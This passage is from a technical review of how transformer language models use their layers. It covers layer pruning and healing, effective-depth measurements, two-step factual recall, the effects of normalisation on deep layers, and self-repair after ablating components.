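Men and colleagues speculated that pruning hurts writing tasks because small errors accumulate over a long answer. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) gave models 200 arithmetic problems such as "(7 + 5) − 6" and looked only at the first token of the answer, so errors could not accumulate. Deleting a single layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B sharply reduced both the probability of the correct token and how often it ranked first among all tokens, which shows that pruning damaged the arithmetic itself.

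They also found specific failures in code. For example, deleting layer 23 of Qwen-2.5-7B caused many more unbalanced parentheses. Repetitive text, which earlier work had blamed for the poor results, did not explain them. In Llama and Qwen, the text stayed largely fluent after deletions near the layers whose removal hurt maths and code most. In Mistral 7B, deleting layer 24 made the model ramble after a valid answer but did not lower its score.

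Shrestha and colleagues then deleted 25% of the layers and healed the models on answers that the intact models had written. Llama kept nearly 90% of its original performance on tests with listed options, but only 63.4% on tests that required it to write maths, code or summaries. To give recovery a better chance, they trained all the weights of the pruned models on the intact models' solutions to GSM8K training problems, then tested them on new problems from the same set:

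| Model | Intact | Pruned | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 46.1% | – | 11.3% |

Llama and Qwen recovered a great deal, which suggests that much of what they needed was still in the remaining layers or was quick to relearn. But all three models stayed far below their original scores. Shrestha and colleagues also tested Minitron, a version of Llama-3.1 that had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. After further fine-tuning, it solved 23.9% of GSM8K problems, about half the baseline score. They treat this result as only suggestive, because Minitron had more layers removed and was trained differently, and they do not claim that full recovery is impossible.

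Models that reason at length before answering are even more fragile. Wang and colleagues deleted one to three layers from Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B and allowed up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Qwen's MMLU score declined only gradually as more layers were deleted. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, Qwen's accuracy at the largest token budget was about 45% with one layer deleted and 15% with two, averaged over three ways of choosing the layers. With two layers deleted, raising the budget from 512 to 8,192 tokens improved accuracy only from 8% to 15%.

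The pruned models often got stuck repeating themselves. Wang and colleagues counted a text as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least ten times. Looping texts made up 10% of the intact Qwen's output, 40% after they deleted the layer with the lowest BI, and 100% after they deleted two. Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning almost eliminated the loops, but accuracy remained well below the original. In s1.1-7B, fine-tuning also brought the rate at which the model checked its work and backtracked close to the original level, but the model still broke problems into subgoals less often than before pruning.

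The choice of layers had a large effect. Wang and colleagues deleted two layers from Qwen3-8B, then fine-tuned it with low-rank additions on 1,000 examples. With the best of five learning rates, the model solved 17 of the 30 problems when they had deleted the deepest layers except the last (33 and 34), but only 6 when they had deleted the layers with the lowest BI (17 and 20). These scores are noisy and somewhat inflated, since the researchers chose the learning rate using the same 30 problems, but the gap is wide. The result fits Westerhoff and colleagues' finding that this model could skip late layers with little harm but gained from repeating layers 18 to 22. Apparently, a layer that barely changes the stream's direction can still be important for reasoning.

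### Removable layers and stored knowledge

Gromov and colleagues infer that shallow layers probably play a critical role in storing knowledge and that deeper layers matter more for computations such as mathematical reasoning. They also allow that current training methods may make poor use of the deeper layers. Their experiments show that the remaining layers are enough for a good MMLU score, but not that the deleted layers stored no knowledge.

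For example, layers 10 and 25 of a model might both store the fact that Miles Davis played the trumpet. Deleting either layer alone would not affect the answer. If we took each result to mean that the deleted layer did not store the fact, we would wrongly conclude that the model did not store it at all. Deleting both layers would reveal the mistake, but if deleting a long run of layers lowers the score, the drop does not show which layer stored what.

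A flat MMLU score also covers only some of what a model knows, because each question lists the right answer and the model only has to recognise it. Men and colleagues classed two of their other tests as knowledge tests, and after the nine-layer cut to Llama-2 7B, the score rose from 71.6 to 74.7 on one and fell from 64.6 to 48.0 on the other. The score for choosing the right Chinese idiom to fill a gap fell from 41.7 to 24.7. The labels are also imprecise. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) points out that most tasks need both knowledge and reasoning, and places tasks on a continuum between the two.

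Healing is a further complication because the model may relearn facts that the deleted layers had stored. Gromov and colleagues argue that healing repairs the join between the layers on either side of the cut and does not add knowledge. Their evidence is that the two ways of choosing which layers to delete give very different scores before healing and similar scores afterwards. This fits their view, but the scores could also become similar because both models relearned the same things.

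There are better reasons to doubt that the models relearned much. Healing used at most 328 million tokens of general web text, less than 0.02% of the two trillion or more on which Meta trained Llama-2. For Llama-2 7B, the additions had a rank of only 2. Most importantly, when the researchers chose the block by angular distance, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat even *without* healing, so the unaltered weights of the remaining layers were enough to preserve it, at least for moderate cuts. The reported MMLU results may overstate the improvement from healing, however, because where the standard rank of 64 did harm, the researchers picked the rank that gave the best MMLU accuracy. For Mistral 7B, lower ranks improved MMLU accuracy but worsened the loss on web text.

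Under the simpler rule, which deletes the deepest layers except the last, Llama-2 70B's accuracy soon fell close to the level of guessing, but brief fine-tuning restored most of it. If the fine-tuning added little knowledge, the remaining layers already held the knowledge the model needed, in a form the shortened model could not use. A sharp drop after deletion therefore does not prove that the deleted layers held the missing knowledge. The same caution applies to Song and colleagues' single-layer results, which involved no fine-tuning.

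The claim that deeper layers do the reasoning needs similar care. GSM8K scores stay low even after fine-tuning on the same task, which is stronger evidence than a drop without healing. Having too few layers to carry out enough steps for each token probably doesn't explain the whole fall from 79.3% to 51.5%. Deleting a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers leaves 24, and the intact Qwen-2.5-7B solves 89.4% of the problems with 28. It seems more likely that the deleted layers had learned something useful for arithmetic that a short period of fine-tuning could not rebuild, though a model trained from scratch with 24 layers would be a better comparison than Qwen-2.5-7B.

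*Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) supports the same division without deleting any layers. It compared a model's internal states when answering quickly and when reasoning first. In Qwen 7B and Llama 8B, the states were similar in lower layers and diverged in higher ones, as measured by CKA. The paper concludes that models retrieve knowledge in the lower layers and adjust it by reasoning in the higher ones. However, the states might diverge in higher layers simply because a difference between two runs can grow from layer to layer, whatever the layers do.

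## Whether later layers compute anything new

Deleting a layer can show that a model needs it for some task, but not whether the layer uses results computed by earlier layers. An 80-layer model could solve a problem in many dependent steps, or it could finish the main work by layer 40 and use the other 40 to adjust the output probabilities. Csordás and colleagues tried to determine which happens, mainly in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B.

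Among 132 base models on a public leaderboard, deeper models tended to perform better, even after researchers controlled for the widths of the residual stream and the MLPs. But the extra layers could help by doing more of the same work rather than anything new. Studies of this question use the term "effective depth" for how much of the stack does work that later layers or later tokens build on, though each study measures it differently.

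### A change near the middle

The simplest measure compares the length of a layer's contribution with the length of the stream it joins:

$$\frac{\|a_l + m_l\|}{\|h_l\|}$$

If the residual stream has a length of 100, a contribution of length 20 at right angles to it turns it by about 11 degrees, and one of length 5 turns it by about 3 degrees. In Llama 3.1 70B, the ratio of the contribution's length to the stream's length was fairly steady through the first half of the layers, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. The drop was steepest in the attention sublayers.

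The cosine similarity between contribution and stream changed at about the same depth. It was near zero in the first layer, then mostly positive for a stretch, then mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Around the middle it abruptly turned positive. The researchers interpret this to mean that the model stops erasing information there and starts strengthening what the stream already contains.

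The logit lens readout also began to change near the same depth, around the middle of the model. Its KL divergence from the final output began to fall, and the overlap between their top five tokens began to rise. Because three measures agree, a real change at this depth is likely, but none of them shows what the later layers do. The readout could improve partly because the residual stream is moving into coordinates that the unembedding can decode.

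The change from earlier to later layers is less clear in some models. The contributions of later layers fell less in the Qwen 3 models than in Llama, and Qwen 3 32B appeared to use all its layers, with the early ones contributing less than the late ones.

### Which layers build on which

To test dependence directly, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer, $s$, and measured how the contributions of later layers changed. With $\bar{h}$ for the stream in the altered run, the relative change at a later layer $l$ is

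$$\frac{\|(h_{l+1} - h_l) - (\bar{h}_{l+1} - \bar{h}_l)\|}{\|h_{l+1} - h_l\|}$$

Suppose layer 50 normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 3) when layer 20 is missing. The difference has length 1 and the usual contribution has length 5, so the relative change is 0.2. The researchers recorded the largest relative change over all positions and prompts, because a late layer might depend on an earlier one only in rare cases.

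Skipping a layer in the first half greatly changed what later layers contributed, while skipping one in the second half changed it little. Yet the output probabilities changed about as much in both cases. Layers in the second half therefore matter for the current prediction, but they mostly compute independently of each other.

A variant of the test measured only a layer's effect on future tokens. The researchers picked a position in the text, skipped the layer only up to that position, and measured changes only after it. Layers in the second half of the model had barely any effect, apart from a few at the top. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half refines the prediction for the current token and does not compute intermediate results that later tokens can reuse.

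The architecture causes part of this decline. A layer's output at one position can reach later positions only through the attention sublayers of the layers above it. With layers numbered from 0 to 79, layer 10 has 69 layers above it, layer 60 has 19, and layer 79 has none. The effect on future tokens must therefore shrink to zero by the last layer of any transformer. The abrupt drop near the middle is more informative, because dozens of layers could still pass the information on at that point.

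The measure also misses an important way that late layers can affect later computation, because both runs use the same text. When a model writes its own answer, the late layers help choose each token, and every later position can then read that token. This may be why deleting late layers can ruin long written answers even though those layers pass on little within the residual stream.

Most of these measurements come from ten randomly chosen GSM8K problems, so they are weak evidence about rarer kinds of text. The pattern recurred in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B and, less strongly, in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers did not seem to use each other's results from previous positions. The model began integrating information across positions at around layer 40, and a single layer carried most of the information forward.

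Csordás and colleagues also tested whether particular layers depend on specific earlier ones. They subtracted one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer, without letting the changes spread further. Most of the effects were weak, but a few pairs of layers, often far apart, showed noticeably stronger ones. They suggest that these pairs belong to mechanisms such as induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Some layers therefore do build on earlier ones, even where layers generally depend little on each other.

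### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem by combining intermediate results, problems with more steps should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues summarised where the work happens with a depth score, the average layer index weighted by importance:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

Here $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later layers at future positions, averaged over those later layers. The researchers also used a version based on changes in the output. Suppose only layers 10, 20 and 30 have an effect, with values of 4, 3 and 1. The score is (40 + 60 + 30) / 8 = 16.25. If a harder problem raised the effect of layer 30 to 3, the score would rise to 19.

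They calculated the score on MATH, a set of maths problems graded by difficulty, and on MQuAKE, whose questions require chaining together a known number of facts. With 20 examples at each level, the score stayed flat as problems became harder or required more facts.

Another test measured, within single problems, how much the predictions for the answer changed when the residual stream at one token and one layer was replaced with an average vector. If the change is small from some layer on, the model no longer needs that token's information in those layers. If the model solved a sum step by step across its layers, the numbers for the last step should stay important until deeper layers than those for the first. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers were about equally important until the middle of the model. The result was less clear for a question that required two linked facts, though the second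 half of the model again had little effect.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) extended these tests in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* They located the transition in Qwen-2.5 models in three ways: where the average cosine between contributions and stream turns positive, where the logit lens's KL divergence falls below half its maximum, and where the overlap between the top five tokens first exceeds 0.3. The table gives the share of the stack up to that point for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K:

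| Parameters | Layers | Cosine | KL divergence | Top-five overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7 billion | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32 billion | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

On the cosine measure, the share does not grow with model size, so a larger model has more layers on both sides of the transition. On the readout measures, the share rises slightly. Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models repeat the same pattern over more layers. But the measures disagree about how many layers remain for refinement after the transition. In the largest model, 17 remain by the cosine measure and only 3 by top-five overlap. The KL measure can also vary widely between benchmarks. In a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, it put the transition at layer 20 on HellaSwag, layer 24 on competition maths and layer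 1 on GSM8K. Hu and colleagues acknowledge some instability in their measures.

Hu and colleagues also compared base and instruction-tuned models with versions from DeepSeek's R1-distilled series, which were trained to write out long chains of reasoning. The reasoning models did not use a larger share of their layers. They attribute these models' better results to reasoning over more text rather than to deeper computation for each token. This seems plausible, but a model fine-tuned on another model's reasoning may change less internally than one that learned to reason another way.

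Effective depth hardly varied with the task either. For the 32-billion-parameter model in the table, the cosine turned positive at layer 43 on HellaSwag, 46 on GSM8K and 43 on AIME24. But these figures are averages over all the tokens in an answer, and many of the tokens in a solution to a hard problem are easy. The average could stay the same even if a few difficult tokens needed many more layers.

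In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) avoided this by asking for a single token. Each prompt was a short story that stated a chain of family relations and ended with an unfinished sentence such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", so the model had to combine the relations in one pass. The chains had 2 to 10 links, with 100 stories per length. In most of the smaller models, the logit lens's accuracy began to rise at the same layer regardless of chain length. In several larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it began to rise several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Long chains may need more layers, but a model that is less confident in an answer throughout will also rank it first at a later layer.

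Curth and colleagues patched the residual stream between stories that differed in one relation, to find the layers at which information about that relation moved to the final position. With longer chains of relations, the movement generally started at earlier layers. They call the overall evidence for adaptive depth in pretrained models limited, but found clearer signs of it in GPT-2 and Pythia models that they had fine-tuned on the task.

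The depth score would not rise if a model used additional earlier layers on harder problems. If it uses layers 30 to 40 equally on an easy problem and layers 20 to 40 equally on a hard one, it uses nearly twice as many layers on the hard problem, but the score falls from 35 to 30. A flat score on MATH and MQuAKE is therefore evidence that harder problems do not shift computation towards later layers, but weaker evidence that they use no more layers in total.

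### Two-step recall

Some prompts require a model to find one fact before it can look up another. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model can identify John Lennon and then recall Yoko Ono. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) looked for these two steps in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia models.

They built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and removed those that a model could answer from an incomplete prompt. For example, a model that completed "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" might just associate the song with her. To decode what the stream represented, they used Patchscopes, which copies a vector from one prompt into another designed to make the model describe it. They copied the vector at the last token of "Imagine" into a prompt containing short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung,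 then checked whether the model wrote about John Lennon. They also checked for Yoko Ono in the vector at the last token of the question.

Among questions that the models answered correctly, the average layers at which each entity first appeared were:

| Model | Layers | First answer (John Lennon) | Final answer (Yoko Ono) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
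| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 |

Two-step recall predicts this order, but a gap of fewer than four layers is hard to interpret because the averages cover different sets of questions. In Llama 3 70B, the method found the first answer in 63% of cases and the final one in 86%. Patchscopes also runs the copied vector through further layers, and those layers might look up the performer of "Imagine". Like a trained lens, Patchscopes could therefore make an answer appear earlier than the model would normally compute it.

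These findings conflict with a broad claim that models do not combine intermediate results, but they fit the narrower claim about the second half of the stack. In Llama 3 70B, both answers first appear, on average, in the first half, and later layers turn the answer into a prediction. Biran and colleagues decoded the contribution of each sublayer at the last position. In 48% of cases, the predicted token ranked highest in the output of at least one MLP, and the first such MLP was at layer 68 on average.

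They also tested whether some questions fail because the model identifies John Lennon too late, after the layers that could have looked up his wife. They took questions where the model answered correctly about each fact separately but got the combined question wrong. They then copied the stream from a later layer back to an earlier one at the same position and continued the run. With the best choice of layers, this corrected up to 66% of the errors.

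That result supports the idea that later layers lack abilities that earlier ones have. It probably overstates how often questions fail because the first answer appears too late, since a 32-layer model has 496 ways to pair a later layer with an earlier one, and the researchers counted a question as corrected if any pair worked. A chance success is less likely with names than with multiple-choice letters, however. The timing evidence is mixed. The first answer appeared later in failed questions than in correct ones in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

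Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability research has found mechanisms that span many layers. They cite Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, who traced many different circuits, including one for addition. They think such circuits usually combine simple operations into one more complex operation. They know of no evidence that the same mechanism produces the output directly in some cases and supplies an intermediate result to another complex mechanism in others.

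Two-step recall is a plausible case of later layers computing something new. Biran and colleagues selected two-step questions for which the model could also complete the first step alone, such as "The performer of Imagine is" with "John Lennon". The name is the output of that shorter prompt, but in the two-step question it appears to be an intermediate step. Confirming this would require showing that the same components find "John Lennon" in both cases and that the later lookup depends on them. The J-lens results on Claude Sonnet 4.5 add causal evidence for such intermediate steps, since removing the direction for a concept such as "Mars" changed the model's final answer.

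Averaging over layers could easily hide such a circuit. Suppose layer 45 of an 80-layer model supplies a name that only layer 60 uses, and skipping layer 45 changes layer 60's contribution by 0.5. If the contributions of the other 33 later layers do not change, the average effect is 0.5 / 34, or about 0.015. The depth score would give layer 45 almost no weight, even if the answer depended on it.

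Taking the maximum over prompts does not fully solve the problem. The relative change compares whole vectors, so losing one name might alter a contribution by only a few percent. If none of the ten or twenty prompts requires the circuit, it won't show up in any summary of the results. A fairer test would skip layers on questions that a model has been shown to answer in two steps, and measure the effect on the specific names involved.

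### A stretched-out version of a smaller model

If a deeper model computes things that a shallower one cannot, its internal states should be hard to predict from the shallower model's. Csordás and colleagues tested this on the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, which have 28 and 48 layers. They trained a linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one, more than 1,300 in all, and measured the length of each map's error relative to the length of the vector it was predicting.

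Each layer of the small model best predicted layers at about the same relative depth in the large one, so middle layers matched middle layers and late layers matched late layers. If the large model had completed the small model's computation early and then computed something new, its later layers should have been hard to predict from any layer of the small one. The researchers conclude that the large model mainly spreads the same kind of computation over more, smaller steps.

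This is good evidence that the two models process text in a similar order. It is weaker evidence on whether later layers compute anything new, because even the best map can leave part of the vector unexplained, and anything the small model never computes would be in that part. If the map missed a few directions that held an intermediate answer, the total error would barely change. The experiment also covers only one pair of models, a limitation acknowledged in the paper.

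Layers that repeat the same kind of work can still improve a model. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) describes a possibility called ensemble averaging, in which many layers make similar estimates with different errors, so adding layers makes the average more accurate. The loss then falls as a power of the number of layers. Each extra layer helps less than the one before, which would fit the diminishing returns from greater depth.

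### Why later contributions weigh less

One proposed cause is where transformers normalise. In most modern language models, each sublayer normalises its input but adds its output to the stream unnormalised, an arrangement known as pre-normalisation. The stream therefore tends to grow with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025), a proposal for keeping the stream's length under control, gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose every layer adds an independent random vector of length 1. The expected squared length of the sum after $L$ layers is

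$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|h_L\|^2\big] = \sum_{l=1}^{L} 1 = L$$

so its length is about $\sqrt{L}$. After 4 layers the stream has a length of 2, and a new contribution of length 1 at right angles turns it by about 27 degrees. After 64 layers the length is 8, and the same contribution turns it by only 7 degrees. To change the stream as much as an early layer does, a late layer has to write a longer vector. A model can learn to do this with larger weights, but as Csordás and colleagues point out, weight decay discourages it.

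*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) showed that the expected scale of the residual stream grows with depth under pre-normalisation and stays constant under post-normalisation, in which the model normalises the stream after each addition. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) also derived linear growth in the stream's variance and noted that blocks near the output therefore have less effect.

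In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that this growth is the root cause of weak deep layers. The derivative of a layer's output with respect to its input is the identity matrix (from the residual connection) plus a term that shrinks as the stream grows. If that term becomes very small, the layer passes on almost exactly what it received. Assuming normally distributed, independent inputs and weights, they express the variance $\sigma_l^2$ of the stream, up to constant factors, as

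$$\sigma_l^2 \sim \sigma_1^2 \prod_{k=1}^{l-1}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sigma_k}\right)$$

From this they prove that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. Their claim that very deep layers approach the identity relies on the exponential case, but the formula implies much slower growth. Each step adds $\sigma_l$ to the variance, so a variance that starts at 1 reaches roughly 250 by layer 32. If it doubled at every layer, it would pass two billion. The theory therefore makes it plausible that late layers are weaker, but doesn't show that they must become nearly useless.

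The experiments are more convincing. Sun, Song and colleagues trained two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they applied normalisation. In the pre-normalised model, removing most layers after the first did little harm to scores on an easy science test. In the post-normalised model, the early layers were dispensable and the deep layers mattered more. BERT-Large, an older post-normalised model, showed the same pattern. So where a model normalises affects which layers matter, at least in these models.

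Growth in the stream's length probably doesn't explain everything in Llama 3.1 70B. If the length grew as $\sqrt{l}$ and contributions kept a constant length, their relative size would fall by 29% between layers 20 and 40, and by less than 3% between layers 39 and 41. Such growth would produce a gradual decline, not a sharp drop in the middle, and it wouldn't explain why contributions switch from erasing to strengthening.

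The training task may also affect how much of its depth a model uses. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, requiring some to predict the text of both questions and answers and others to predict only the answers. Questions are largely unpredictable, so a model that has to predict them may spend its later layers adjusting probabilities. The ordinary transformer used noticeably more of its layers when it only had to predict answers. MoEUT, a design that applies the same layers repeatedly, used more of its depth even when it also had to predict questions. These conclusions rest on a handful of examples inspected by hand.

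In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) examined 26 protein language models, which predict the amino acids in a protein. The models came from seven families and were trained to predict the next token, fill in masked tokens or reverse a gradual corruption of the sequence. Skipping late layers generally had little effect on later computation under all three kinds of training, so left-to-right prediction cannot be the only cause. This pattern became stronger with model size in most families, but not in ProGen3, a sparse family that activates only part of the network for each token. In another family, ESM3, the layers with the least effect were mostly early ones.

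### Trying to make deep layers do more

Sun, Song and colleagues propose a remedy called LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input to each sublayer in layer $l$ (counting from 1) by $1/\sqrt{l}$. At layer 16, for example, the sublayers receive vectors a quarter of their usual length. This slows the stream's growth. In a 130-million-parameter model, the variance at the last layer reached about 175 with ordinary pre-normalisation and about 25 with the scaling.

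Models trained this way predicted text better:

| Model | Training tokens | Measure | Pre-normalised | With scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-style, 130 million | 2.2 billion | perplexity | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| LLaMA-style, 1 billion | 8.9 billion | perplexity | 17.02 | 15.71 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 billion | perplexity | 20.62 | 19.57 |
| OLMo, 7 billion | 20 billion | loss | 2.69 | 2.50 |

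With the scaling, the one-billion-parameter LLaMA-style model also scored 1.9 points higher on average after fine-tuning on commonsense questions. The direct evidence that deep layers contribute more comes from the 130-million-parameter model, where removing them did more harm with the scaling than without it. A better loss does not show that deep layers are the reason, and because the method shrinks their inputs as well as the stream, it is not obvious that their relative contribution should rise.

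A later test found the opposite effect on depth. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 200 and 400 billion tokens, far more text than Sun, Song and colleagues had used. In the larger model, the loss was 1.97 with LayerNorm Scaling and 1.96 without it. LayerNorm Scaling also lowered the depth score, and the model's readouts reached their best accuracy at an earlier layer. The advantage in the earlier experiments may therefore shrink with longer training.

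Kapl and colleagues instead start training with a shallow model and repeatedly insert copies of its middle layers. Their version of this method, LIDAS, raised the depth score and left the loss of the larger model at 1.96. The score on maths word problems rose from 13.8% to 18.6%, whereas with LayerNorm Scaling it was 11.0%. Skipping late layers also did more damage in models grown this way. These results suggest that a model can learn to use its later layers more without predicting ordinary text any better, and that doing so may help with reasoning. However, Kapl and colleagues were comparing their own method with a rival, and growing a model changes more than how it uses its depth.

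The same caution applies to newer proposals. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, Chen and Wei (2026) return to post-normalisation with a modified residual connection, and report stable training beyond 1,000 layers and better results than pre-normalisation at every depth from 64 to 1,024. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes another method, found that LayerNorm Scaling performed worse beyond 96 layers, while ordinary pre-normalised models stopped improving after 256. A model must train stably at great depth before it can use many layers, but neither result shows that the additional layers build on one another's computations.

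## Self-repair: how much later components compensate after an ablation

If removing a layer does little harm, the layer may have contributed little, or it may have contributed a lot and later layers compensated for part of the loss by changing their outputs. Researchers call this compensation self-repair. They measure it by comparing how much a component adds to a prediction in the intact model with how much the prediction loses when they ablate that component.

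### Direct, indirect and total effects

McGrath and colleagues take three definitions from causal inference. Each is a change in one token's logit, on one prompt, when an ablation replaces a component's output:

- The total effect is the change when everything after the component is free to respond.
- The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps the output it had in the intact run.
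- The indirect effect is the change when the component keeps its own output, but later components take the outputs they would have had after the ablation.

The table applies these definitions to ablating the second layer of the made-up three-layer model. The embedding and the first layer together add 1.5 to the logit of "trumpet" in every row.

| | Second layer | Third layer | Logit | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
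| Intact run | 2.0 | −0.5 | 3.0 | – |
| Direct effect | 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| Indirect effect | 2.0 | 0.7 | 4.2 | +1.2 |
| Total effect | 0 | 0.7 | 2.2 | −0.8 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here because the logit is a plain sum of contributions. They may not add up if the ablation also changes the divisor in the final normalisation. Researchers also use "direct effect" for the contribution itself, here 2.0, and describe the ablation as changing it by −2.0.

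A component can have a direct effect on a prediction only through its output at the position where the model makes that prediction. Its outputs at earlier positions can affect the prediction's logits only through a later attention sublayer.

We can calculate a direct effect without running the model again. Let $c_i$ be the output of component $i$ at the last position, counting the embedding as a component, so that $h_L = \sum_i c_i$. With $u_t$ for the vector of token $t$ in the unembedding matrix, the token's logit is

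$$z_t = \frac{h_L}{\sigma(h_L)}\,G\,u_t = \sum_i \frac{c_i\,G\,u_t}{\sigma(h_L)}$$

Now replace $c_i$ with $\tilde{c}_i$, leave the other outputs alone, and keep the divisor at $\sigma(h_L)$. All the other terms cancel, and the change in the logit is

$$\Delta\text{DE}_i = \frac{\tilde{c}_i\,G\,u_t}{\sigma(h_L)} - \frac{c_i\,G\,u_t}{\sigma(h_L)}$$

Each fraction is a logit-lens readout of a single component's output, using the divisor from the intact run. The first fraction is zero under zero ablation and usually close to zero under resample ablation, where the unrelated prompt seldom favours the same token. The readout of $c_i$ in the intact run is therefore the component's direct effect.

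The derivation works only if the divisor stays fixed. Suppose the final stream is (8, 6), the last layer wrote (5, 2) of it, and the vector for "trumpet" is (2, 0). The divisor is 7.07 and the logit is 2.26, of which the last layer contributes 1.41. Removing that layer leaves (3, 4). The logit would be 0.85 with the old divisor, but the model computes a new divisor of 3.54, which makes it 1.70. Removing the layer therefore lowers the logit by only 0.57 instead of 1.41, even though there is no later layer to compensate.

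### The self-repair formula

Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between what happened to the logit and what the direct effect predicts:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing else changed, ablating the head would lower that logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Other outcomes for the same head would be:

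| Change in the logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 0 | no net response |
| −0.2 | 0.3 | partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | full repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | repair larger than the loss |
| −0.9 | −0.4 | downstream breakage |

In the last case, later components did worse because they had relied on the head. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and do not count it as repair, although the same formula measures both. A negative value can also mean repair if the head works against the correct token. If such a head subtracts 0.5 from the token's logit and ablating it raises the logit by only 0.2, the formula gives −0.3 because later components have offset part of the change.

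The formula does not distinguish a later component that adds more to the logit after the ablation from one that subtracts less, because both raise the logit above the predicted value. The formula also applies only to ablations, whereas the corrections that Patrawala and colleagues found between adjacent layers occur in ordinary runs.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues came across self-repair in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) while working out how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Li and Janson later used the same task to compare ablations. If a sentence has Mary and John visiting a shop and John then handing over a drink, the model should name Mary as the recipient. The researchers scored the model by subtracting the logit of the wrong name, "John", from the logit of the right name, "Mary". Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56,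 and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

They tested which heads affect the logits directly and found that three heads in layers 9 and 10 raise this difference the most. These heads, which the researchers called name movers, attend from the last position to the names, mainly the correct one, and copy what they attend to. Two other heads lower the logit of the name they attend to.

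To check whether they had missed any name movers, they ablated the three they had found all at once. They used mean ablation, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names. This removed information about the original names while preserving the grammar. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the model to fail.

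They then repeated the test for direct effects in the ablated model. Several heads that had contributed little before were now among the main contributors, and the two heads that worked against the right name did so less. One of these even began to favour it. The researchers labelled eight heads as backup name movers:

- four behaved much like the original name movers
- two attended equally to both names and copied both
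- two mainly followed the repeated name, in the example "John"

The list includes heads with an effect of at least 2% after the ablation, a cut-off the researchers describe as arbitrary. Two of the eight heads are in layer 9, as are two of the three name movers. Heads in the same layer take the same residual stream as input and cannot affect each other, so the ablation cannot have changed the output of these two. They are on the list because their contribution after the ablation was large enough, and "backup" is a poor description of them.

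The 5% figure compares the loss with the whole logit difference, to which other components also contribute, so it does not mean that the model repaired 95% of the damage. To find the repaired share, we would have to compare the loss with what the three name movers had contributed directly. The researchers left open whether such compensation occurs outside this task and model.

### Whole sublayers in a 7-billion-parameter model

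McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a larger model on a different task. They studied a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters, built like DeepMind's Chinchilla, on 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. A typical prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball". For every attention and MLP sublayer, they measured the direct effect on the logit of the model's top token at the last position, and the total effect of resample ablation there, averaged over replacement outputs from 15 other prompts.

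They found that the direct effect was larger than the total effect in most layers and on most prompts. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, because ablating a sublayer removes its own contribution and might also remove something that later layers need. Except in late layers, the two measures were also poorly correlated, so they would rank sublayers differently.

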